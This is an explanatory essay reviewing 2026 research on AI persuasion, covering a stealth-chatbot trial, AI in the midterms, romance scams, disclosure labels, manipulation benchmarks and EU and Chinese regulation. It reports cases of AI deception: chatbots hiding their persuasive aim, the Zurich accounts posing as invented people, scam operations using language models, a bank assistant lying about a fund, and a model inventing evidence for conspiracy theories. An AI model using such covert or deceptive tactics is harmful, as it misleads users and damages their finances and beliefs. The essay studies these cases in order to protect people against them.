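In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of it without saying that this was its purpose. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI system openly tried to change their minds. Kalla registered the experiment's plan in advance.

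| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Share of the comparison group that the average person would now be beyond, on a bell curve | 51% | 64% |

The open conversation led about 21 more people in 100 to give the answer the AI system had argued for, compared with about one more in 100 after eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The yes-or-no question counts only people who change sides, so it misses smaller shifts that the attitude measure picks up.

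The stealth effect may be zero. If the groups were of equal size and we ignore any adjustment for people's earlier answers, the margin of error is about 0.085 standard deviations either way. The true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.12, which is only a third of what one open conversation achieved.

This is evidence against the idea that small slants in everyday answers add up to a large effect. GPT-4o's default account of two historical events moved readers by 0.14 standard deviations in one sitting, while the chatbot here tried to change people's minds for eight weeks and probably had a smaller effect. But the result covers only one policy, and people talk to chatbots about economic policy much less often than about their work or families.

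### Why the effect was so small

The average effect may have been small because the policy hardly ever came up. If a covert argument works as well as an open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36, an average of 0.034 would mean that only about 9% of the group ever received one (0.034 ÷ 0.36). The assistant would then be persuasive but rarely have the chance to persuade, and it could have a large effect on a subject its users raise every day. If half the group had received a covert argument, the effect on those people would be about 0.07, and the assistant would be only weakly persuasive even when the policy came up.

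Conversation records could help tell these apart. The stealth chatbot behaves like the ordinary one until economic policy first comes up, so researchers can compare the people who raised the subject in one group with those who raised it in the other. Comparing people within the stealth group who did and didn't raise it would be misleading, because someone who asks about economic policy differs from someone who only wants recipes.

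Another possibility is that the subject came up but people heard too little argument. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling it to be brief cut its side of the conversation from about 1,226 words to 588, and the effect did not detectably weaken. But when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, only 5.7% of those who had started out believing the theory more than not came to doubt it more than they believed it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version. So length may not matter much if the facts are included. Even so, a covert chatbot would struggle to fit 588 words against rent control into an answer about how to word a letter to a landlord.

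Two experiments give no reason to think that the secrecy itself weakened the arguments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered experiment with British participants in July 2026, found that a chatbot was less persuasive on policy issues when people knew that it meant to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, announcing the intention made no detectable difference. But secrecy does limit what a chatbot can do, because it has to wait for an opening, answer the question it was asked, and drop the subject when the user does.

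The open conversation may also have had an advantage because it came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to wear off. In the large British experiments with GPT-4o, around 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect of the covert arguments had also fallen to 40% on average by the time Kalla measured attitudes, it would originally have been about 0.085 standard deviations, which is still small.

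Comparing Kalla's three groups can't separate these explanations, because the open conversation differed from the stealth treatment in frequency, amount of argument, secrecy and timing all at once. The design does cleanly measure the effect of giving people a slanted assistant and letting them use it as they like, and his conclusion depends on that effect. Kalla argues that chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

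That seems right for politics and for assistants that wait for questions. It is less clear for an assistant that can raise a subject itself. The companion apps that pressed users not to leave kept them for only about a minute, but an app that sends the first message every morning has more chances to influence them. Some subjects also come up without the assistant raising them, as when Ines opens her bank's app to talk about money.

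### When people bring up the subject

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite strangers to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to any comment that succeeds. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there, some written as if by invented people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. They told the forum's moderators only after the posting had ended, and dropped their plan to publish the results after a public outcry in April 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the AI accounts' tactics.

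In a leaked summary, the Zurich researchers claimed that their accounts earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. If so, covert persuasion by AI can work on people who aren't being paid to listen. But everyone who posts on the forum has asked to hear the other side, and awarding a delta is a public gesture that takes almost no effort. The researchers also had no control over who wrote the human comments or when, so the comparison wasn't randomised. The episode mainly suggests that hiding the AI's involvement was no great obstacle to persuading people who wanted to hear opposing arguments.

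*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book they would actually receive. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored, and the researchers studied how chatbots could steer people towards them.

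A hidden slant in such a chatbot affects every conversation, because all its users want to talk about books. Few of them will have a settled view about which of several unfamiliar novels is best. Kalla's participants, by contrast, already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot had to argue against it. His result is therefore weak evidence about purchases, though a free book also matters much less than Ines's savings.

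### The midterms

In the 2026 midterm campaign, some American candidates used chatbots to text voters. The chatbots send the first message, then use campaign material to converse with anyone who replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts and got more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, sent 23,000 and got about 400, or 1.7%.

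These rates are about what we would expect from the exposure argument. The people who did reply were often willing to talk. A partner at Vector told CBS News that 10% to 20% of them stayed for at least an hour. He described one woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. The firm had trained its system in deep canvassing, which had worked better for people going door to door than for chatbots in the British experiments.

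Long conversations with a candidate's chatbot are not evidence that it changed votes. People who spend an hour texting it probably care about politics more than most, and many may have supported the candidate already. Vendors score each voter's support for the candidate, but a high score at the end of a conversation doesn't show how strongly the voter supported the candidate beforehand.

Researchers would struggle to detect the effect by comparing voters who got a text with voters who didn't. Suppose 1.2% of people reply and the conversation changes one in 20 of their votes. That is six changed votes for every 10,000 people texted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 11 million people in each group. A better method is to wait until people reply and then randomly give half of them a chatbot that discusses something harmless, as the Miami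 canvassers did with recycling. About 1,600 people per group would then be enough, if they answered a survey afterwards. Vector had over 20 times that many conversations.

Far more money went into advertisements. By the last weekend before the election on 3 November, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found nearly 300 ads that used AI-generated material, most sponsored by Republicans. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that sponsors spent over $187 million promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. One showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Another video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat in Michigan, laughing at cards that celebrated the attacks of 11 September. Both men won, in a national landslide for their party that many polls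 had predicted.

These television and online advertisements use AI-generated pictures, but they can't answer a viewer's objections as an AI can in conversation. Many were also too absurd to fool anybody, and voters may have found them manipulative.

Foreign governments did no better, as far as anyone can tell. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from one another. The Russian operation known as Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts in a campaign aimed at American, Israeli and French elections. OpenAI reported on an Iran-linked campaign that had published about 100 articles under false names, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations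 fail at the first step, reaching people. AI makes posts easier to produce, but these operations already had plenty of posts and few readers.

### What an election result can't tell us

Talarico's victory does not show whether the Bible video worked, and a loss would not have shown it either. Nobody can observe the same election without the video. If a candidate wins by four points after such a video, she might have won by six without it, or by only two without it if the video annoyed people and backfired.

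Comparing different races doesn't solve the problem, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close result. Accurate polls don't solve it either, because a poll taken in October already includes the effect of anything voters saw in September. A small effect is also hard to detect in a landslide, since a one-point shift leaves nearly every winner in place.

Still, the results do show that AI didn't give either party the power to change most voters' minds, because the party that spent the most on AI advertisements lost badly. The predicted upheaval hadn't appeared in 2024 either, which the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* attributes partly to the difficulty of reaching the intended audience and the limits of targeted messages. But the effect of AI could still be anywhere between none and enormous, and election results can't show how large it is.

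### Where is all the AI persuasion?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the experimental results don't carry over to the real world, because AI systems can win a debate but can't make people listen. AI systems now out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments, and every campaign and intelligence agency has access to them. If they worked as well outside experiments, he reasons, somebody would be using them successfully and we would see the results, but he finds none.

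He thinks this matters for more than elections. AI systems have improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and it is unclear whether they will do as well at "fuzzy" tasks, where success is hard to define. Persuasion is a rare fuzzy task where we can compare test results with real events. If test results are a poor guide to real events here, they may also be a poor guide to how well AI does fuzzier work such as AI research.

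Kalla's paper appeared just over a week after Tadepalli's post and mostly supports it. Stealth persuasion had almost no effect over eight weeks, even though an AI system in the same experiment could change people's minds in a debate.

A critic could reply that Tadepalli hasn't said what successful AI persuasion would look like to outside observers. Suppose Vector's 35,000 conversations had been as effective as the best experiments suggest and had changed one vote in 20. That would be 1,750 votes spread over many districts, which no newspaper would notice. The absence of visible results is therefore strong evidence against large effects on whole populations, but almost no evidence against effects of this size.

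It may also be too early to tell, because a new technology can be widely available for years before organisations learn to use it. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage". If so, the 2026 midterms showed more about how campaigns used chatbots that year than about what chatbots can do. This is a fair point, but it gets weaker with every election in which chatbots have no clear effect.

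*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues report sizable effects on donations. These findings help answer people who discount the laboratory results because marking a slider commits participants to nothing. But researchers arranged these conversations too, so the findings don't address Tadepalli's point about listening.

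Tadepalli's wider conclusion about fuzzy tasks is shakier. The field results show that a good arguer needs an audience, but the human debaters and canvassers who lost to AI systems would also have changed few votes if nobody had listened to them. Tadepalli could answer that getting an audience is part of persuading, and that AI systems have shown no special talent for it. Whether the gap between experiments and the field is evidence about AI research then depends on whether research has a similar bottleneck outside the skill being tested, which the study of persuasion can't settle.

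### One victim is enough

Average effects are a bad guide to fraud, because a scam can make money even if it fools very few people. A criminal who texts a million people and gets $10,000 from each of 100 victims has made a million dollars, while a campaign that persuades only 100 of a million voters has wasted its money. At that rate, a trial with 3,160 people would probably not include a single victim.

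The criminal can also succeed with a reply rate too low for a campaign to work. By answering a stranger's message, people show that they are lonely, curious or polite, and he can spend the next six weeks only on them. That used to require someone to type all day. A language model can keep up hundreds of affectionate conversations at once, in good English, and remember personal details from each one.

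Official figures show how much money people report losing to internet crime, but they are much less informative about AI's role. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, recorded about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion. It linked roughly 22,000 of those complaints (about 2%) to AI, with losses of almost $900 million (about 4% of the total).

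The true share could be much higher, because victims can't tell whether AI wrote a well-written message, and many never report anything. The share that AI caused could also be lower, because criminals who used a chatbot might have stolen the same money with a human typist. And a complaint can involve AI even if AI persuaded no one, for example when someone sells shares in a fake trading program that supposedly runs on AI.

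The rise in losses reported to the FBI doesn't show whether AI is contributing. Losses almost tripled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period. They have roughly doubled in the three years since. Cryptocurrency, which makes stolen money hard to recover, was already driving much of the growth.

AI helps criminals in at least two ways, and one of them, impersonation, has little to do with persuasion. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with what looked like his finance director and other colleagues, all of them fakes. The criminals had forged the faces and voices of people he reasonably trusted, so they didn't need to win him over with arguments. A scam phone call in a copy of a grandson's voice works the same way.

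Romance scams are closer to the persuasion that researchers study. In 2024 the FBI received nearly 18,000 complaints about them, with losses of $672 million, or about $37,500 each, although a few very large losses raise the average. Many other scams start as a romance but end in a fake investment, and the FBI may count those as investment fraud instead. The victim comes to believe, falsely, that the other person exists and loves her, and to want something she didn't want before. Some victims keep sending money after their families or the police have told them the truth, which suggests that correcting the belief doesn't always remove the attachment.

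Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a language model can do a scammer's work. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, where language models were already widely used, and found that most of the work was routine text conversation. They then had participants exchange messages for a week with a human operator or a language model, without saying which was which. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The study had only 22 participants, so that difference amounts to a few people, and complying with a researcher's request is very different from sending someone your savings. But a week of building trust before making a request is much closer to real fraud than a ten-minute conversation about high-speed rail.

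Fraud does real harm, but we don't know how much of it is due to AI. In politics, we can see AI being used but haven't been able to find harm from it. Better records would help measure AI's part in fraud. Police who seize a scam operation's computers could work out which conversations a language model wrote, and compare the money those brought in with what human operators made in the same weeks.

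### Trials that would settle it

Researchers need to repeat Kalla's experiment with a design that can separate the explanations for its result. They could randomly vary whether the chatbot announces its aim, and whether it waits for the topic to come up or raises it once a week. If the chatbot changed minds only when it raised the topic weekly, the original effect was small because the chatbot had too few opportunities to persuade. If neither version changed minds, even when people discussed the topic at length, ordinary conversations with an assistant would seem to be a poor way to change existing views.

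Such trials would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, researchers would need about 13,600 people per group, or perhaps a third of that if they also used people's answers from before the trial. Few universities could pay for this, but a company with millions of users could recruit enough volunteers in a day. Someone independent would have to hold the data, since the company might not want to publish a large effect.

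Trials should cover more than politics. An investment platform could give each volunteer an assistant that favours steady funds, one that favours risky funds, or one that favours neither. All the funds would be reasonable choices. Investing would come up in every conversation, and researchers could measure where people had put their own money six months later. In a trial about personal choices, people who ask about a quarrel could get an assistant that takes their side or one that also asks how the other person sees it. Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people intended to make amends. In a longer trial, researchers could check a month later whether people had contacted the person they quarrelled with.

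Each result would apply only to the models tested, and by the time an eight-week trial is published, most people are using newer ones. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the trials every year or so, with the same questions and measures. If the effect of stealth stayed near 0.03 while models got better at open debate, the sceptics' account of attention would look well supported. A rise to 0.1 or 0.2 would mean that newer assistants had become able to change people's minds while helping them with something else.

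## How people can be protected from manipulation by AI

Step 5 of the argument is that people and institutions may not notice manipulation, or may not correct it in time. A warning on the screen might have made Ines more careful. The company that built the assistant's model could have tested whether the model would mislead customers, and a regulator could have fined the bank. Researchers have tested several kinds of warning in randomised trials. There is less evidence about testing models, and hardly any about the law.

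### Labels and warnings

The simplest protection is to tell people that a machine wrote what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025; later published in *PNAS Nexus*) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the rest. On a 0–100 scale, support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points. It rose 0.1 points more among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way.

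Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. But the label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages. Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they had an AI label. However, people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, so these judgements are a poor substitute for measuring attitudes before and after people see the argument.

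*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a British experiment from July 2026, tested labels in conversation. Its 1,500 participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and had instructions to hide that goal. One group saw no label, and another saw a card and a banner that read "AI-generated". A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

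Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general warning about language models in two studies with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view on housing policy or another political question.

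| Study | What people saw | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | A label saying that AI wrote the message | No detectable change |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | An "AI-generated" label | No detectable change (13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without it) |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | The label and the chatbot's aim and instructions | Cut in half, to 6.3 points |
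| Orchinik and Rand | A general warning about AI persuasion | Cut by 46% |

The general warnings in the American study reduced the shift by about 2 points on average, while disclosing the aim in the British study reduced it by nearly 7. As a percentage, the warnings' reduction was almost as large. The studies used different topics and chatbots, so these results don't show which method is better. The American paper has also not yet been peer reviewed.

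In their second study, Orchinik and Rand gave some people the general warning and also told them which side the chatbot would argue for. The two together reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. Both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that people who know a chatbot may have a motive can often work out which side it favors. However, disclosure made no detectable difference when an AI system argued against conspiracy theories.

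### Why the aim matters more than the source

Participants in the British experiment hardly needed the label to know that they had talked to an AI chatbot. In every group, 98% to 99% knew this, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. However, they had not known about the chatbot's instructions.

The earlier example of Ines's two funds shows why knowing an assistant's instructions is more useful than knowing that it is an AI. The assistant's recommendation raised her confidence in the risky fund from 50% to 80% because she didn't know that it recommends that fund to everyone. She would learn nothing new from a label saying "AI", but she would learn this from the bank's instructions, and her confidence would stay at 50%.

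A general warning has an effect in between. If it convinces her that one assistant in three has been told to push the risky fund, the same recommendation raises her confidence only to 65%, half the earlier increase.

This example leaves out the assistant's arguments, which may be good whatever its purpose. Participants who had read the chatbot's instructions still changed their views by 6.3 points, and some of that change may have been a reasonable response to evidence. They also reported mentally arguing against the chatbot more but were not detectably angrier, which suggests that they listened more critically and did not just become more stubborn.

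### The cost to good advice

If Ines's assistant is honest, the general warning still reduces her confidence from 80% to 65%, so she gives too little weight to good advice. If only one assistant in 20 has such orders, the warning protects one customer and makes 19 others too sceptical.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, and the true figure could plausibly be as large as 2.4. But people can report the same trust in AI as before and still dismiss a sound argument, and the studies didn't test whether the warning made accurate arguments less persuasive. That effect would matter because chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories.

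Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested measures against misinformation, such as fact-checking and media literacy tips, on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. The American Psychological Association is more optimistic. Its consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a meta-analysis in which teaching people about misleading techniques in advance improved their ability to tell true from false. It also suggests that some of the extra scepticism may come from how studies are designed, for instance when researchers show people more false claims than true ones.

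Disclosing a particular chatbot's instructions avoids most of this problem, because it gives people no reason to distrust an assistant that has no hidden aim. But it depends on the company telling the truth, and a bank that hid its instructions won't want to publish them. In the British experiment, people who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Disclosure would therefore have to be compulsory, and somebody would have to check it. By contrast, a school or a government can give a general warning without the manipulator's cooperation.

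### Pointing out tactics as they happen

Ines might forget a warning by the tenth message. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that points out manipulation during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk choices. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. People could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

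Without the tool, people moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The experiment can't show how much of this reduction the tags caused, because no group got only the notice or only the hidden motive.

The tool also had an advantage that a real one would lack, because its tags came from the chatbot's own plan. The chatbot had to choose a tactic before writing each reply. The researchers had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them and a language model labelled the same 100 replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other. The language model scored at most 0.11 with them, so the researchers abandoned the attempt. The tool's results show what a reliable detector could do for people, but nobody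 has yet built one for this purpose.

Even with the tool, people didn't often confront the chatbot. They offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Smith and colleagues worry that such a tool could make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a system they should leave. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the chatbot's aim, participants trusted AI assistants in general less, whether or not they had the tool. Discovering manipulation, by whatever means, may therefore cause part of this loss of trust.

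### Testing models before release

Developers can also test a model for manipulation before releasing it to the public. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no human participants, with 1,000 scenarios in which a model advises a user over four turns. In one scenario, someone about to retire is choosing between safe deposits and riskier investments. GPT-4o plays the user and also scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, including false urgency, invented authority and encouraging dependence.

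Yue and colleagues tested 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

The test can also show how a model responds to its instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.4 points when the researchers told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, and rose by 0.7 when they gave it goals such as steering the user towards one option. Neither kind of instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. Developers could use such comparisons to find models that a customer like Ines's bank could easily get to manipulate people.

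A high score does not show that a model would change a real person's mind. Yue and colleagues report that simulated users lost more of their independence when models scored higher, but an AI judge scored both the models and the users' independence. Cautious phrasing may also raise a model's score without making it more manipulative. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on several strategies, including obfuscation, after the researchers told it to be objective, and they suggest that it was only phrasing things more cautiously.

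Simulated users often react differently from people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares individual participants with language models meant to imitate them. The models' beliefs changed more often than the participants' did, but by less, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Better simulations may be possible. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a simulated person that kept explicit track of its beliefs scored 81 for likeness to humans, compared with 80 for real people and 64 for ordinary simulations.

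For now, developers can only learn how a model affects people by testing it on people. Akbulut and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro, extending tests that Google had published in its safety report on the model. Using far more manipulative tactics barely changed the number of people who switched sides on policy, so a model could pass a benchmark that only counts tactics and still mislead people with well-chosen facts.

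### What developers promise

The main AI developers differ in how they treat manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation only if someone could use it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale.

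The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it instead through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on dangers other than manipulation, such as weapons and automated AI research. The company addresses manipulation in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Under this document, Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. A business that uses Claude may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against the business's customers.

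A threshold for severe, large-scale harm would not protect Ines, because a bank can mislead its customers with a model that falls far below it. A rule about how a model should treat users covers her case directly, but it protects her only if training makes the model follow it. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories when researchers instructed it to and allowed it to invent evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to assess harmful manipulation as a risk of their most capable models.

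### The European ban

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy notes, and a company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
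2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. An earlier draft also mentioned personality traits, but the final law leaves them out, so Ines's fear of regret probably wouldn't count as a vulnerability.

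The words "aim or effect" matter for systems that nobody designed to manipulate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. But the first condition includes the word "purposefully", and it is unclear how that word applies to a chatbot that has learned to flatter because users rewarded flattery.

Ines's bank meets the first condition, because its assistant lied about the fund's record. The second and third are harder to prove, because nobody knows what she would have done otherwise. Suppose the bank had given half of its customers a neutral assistant, and 25% of them had chosen the risky fund, compared with 40% of those who had the slanted one. This would be good evidence that the slanted assistant changed decisions. But out of every 40 of its customers who chose the risky fund, about 25 would probably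 have chosen it anyway. A regulator could therefore show that the bank had distorted its customers' behaviour as a group, but Ines couldn't prove that she was one of the customers affected. The regulator would also need the bank's records, since few companies publish such comparisons.

Harm raises a similar problem. If the risky fund loses 30%, Ines is $300 poorer, which few courts would call significant harm. If 100,000 customers each lose that much, the total is $30 million. The law mentions harm to groups as well as individuals, so a regulator could argue that harm should be judged by the total.

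The ban also affects the company that supplied the model. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that might deceive people and cause them significant harm. Its provider should take proportionate measures before release, such as technical safeguards and restrictions on use. Providers should also forbid the banned practices in their contracts with businesses. The guidelines allow research into how people respond to deceptive AI, so experiments like those with hidden objectives can continue.

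Even a well-enforced ban might miss changes in what people want. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised the draft Act for protecting only behaviour, because a system could distort someone's preferences now and the harmful behaviour might follow much later. They proposed also prohibiting the purposeful and material manipulation of preferences. The final version still refers to behaviour. Adding preferences would close this gap, but courts would then have to distinguish manipulation from advertising, teaching and ordinary advice, which also change what people want.

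National authorities are responsible for enforcement. As of early October 2026, no fine for manipulation under Article 5 appears to be public. Regulators can also use other laws, which the AI Act leaves in force. In 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million, partly because it had not checked users' ages properly. That case was about personal data, not whether the app had manipulated anyone.

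### What companies have to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Businesses that use AI must label deepfakes, and they must label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial responsibility for it. They must also tell people when a system is being used to recognise their emotions.

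In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) lists large-scale manipulation among the risks that these duties are meant to reduce. The trials suggest that the duties will do little to reduce manipulation in conversations with chatbots. Ines's bank could comply by putting "AI assistant" at the top of the screen, though Ines already knew she was talking to an AI, and it could keep its instructions to the assistant secret. Complying with Article 50 wouldn't by itself make the assistant legal, because Article 5 would still apply.

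Labels are more useful when the deception is about the source itself. The employee in Hong Kong who paid out $25 million would not have done so if the colleagues on his video call had been labeled as fakes. But the criminals would never have added such a label, so protection against them depends on software or people detecting the forgery.

A separate EU regulation already requires more openness in political advertising. An advertisement must carry a notice that it is political and name its sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to choose who would see it, the notice must also explain how. These rules don't cover chatbots, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* proposes them as a model. For Ines, the equivalent would be a message saying that the bank earns more from the risky fund and has told the assistant to recommend it.

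### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, deal with emotional attachment more directly. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It banned them from using emotional manipulation or misleading information to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Companies could not design services with the goal of replacing users' social lives or making users dependent. The services had to remind people that they were talking to AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave easily.

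Under Article 5, a European regulator has to show that a system distorted decisions and that significant harm was likely. An inspector can check for a two-hour reminder or an easy exit without showing either. A companion that begs its user to stay would be an obvious target for a rule requiring an easy exit, but a European regulator would have to show that prolonging the conversation was likely to cause significant harm. However, a company can add the reminder and still train its chatbot to be as hard to leave as possible. The bans on manipulation and on designing for dependence are meant to prevent that, but they are as hard to apply as the European ban.

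The Chinese draft would probably not cover the assistant in Ines's bank, because it gives financial advice and offers no companionship. But the draft also required services to respect the state's political values and avoid content that the state considers a danger to national security. Rules like these can let a government protect its own influence over people while restricting other influences.

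### No single act to detect

For any of these protections to work, someone has to distinguish manipulation from help, which is difficult even when they can read the whole conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the study from which Smith and colleagues adapted their chatbot, two trained people agreed only moderately on how manipulative the conversations were. A strict standard would catch influence that people welcome. A detector that flagged every appeal to emotion would flag good therapists, and a ban on changing preferences could stop Diana's trainer from encouraging her to exercise. A looser standard would allow the assistant that tells Ines only carefully selected truths.

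When the change is gradual, there may be no single conversation to judge. The assistant that suggests quiet places by the sea every year, until Ines no longer thinks of visiting a city, has no hidden instructions for a company to disclose. Its suggestions contain no tactic for a tool to flag, and a benchmark of four-turn conversations would be too short to detect the change. A regulator would struggle to identify a decision that she would not otherwise have made, let alone one that significantly harmed her.

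Companies could look for changes in what people want by comparing groups of users over time. With users' consent, a company could give a random group a version of the assistant that ignores their past choices, while the rest keep the personalised version. Once a year, independent researchers would ask both groups what they would like to do, without the assistant present. If the groups' answers became increasingly different, the researchers would know that the personalised version had changed what people wanted, even though every conversation looked harmless. They would then have to decide whether the change was bad, and users' own satisfaction wouldn't settle that.
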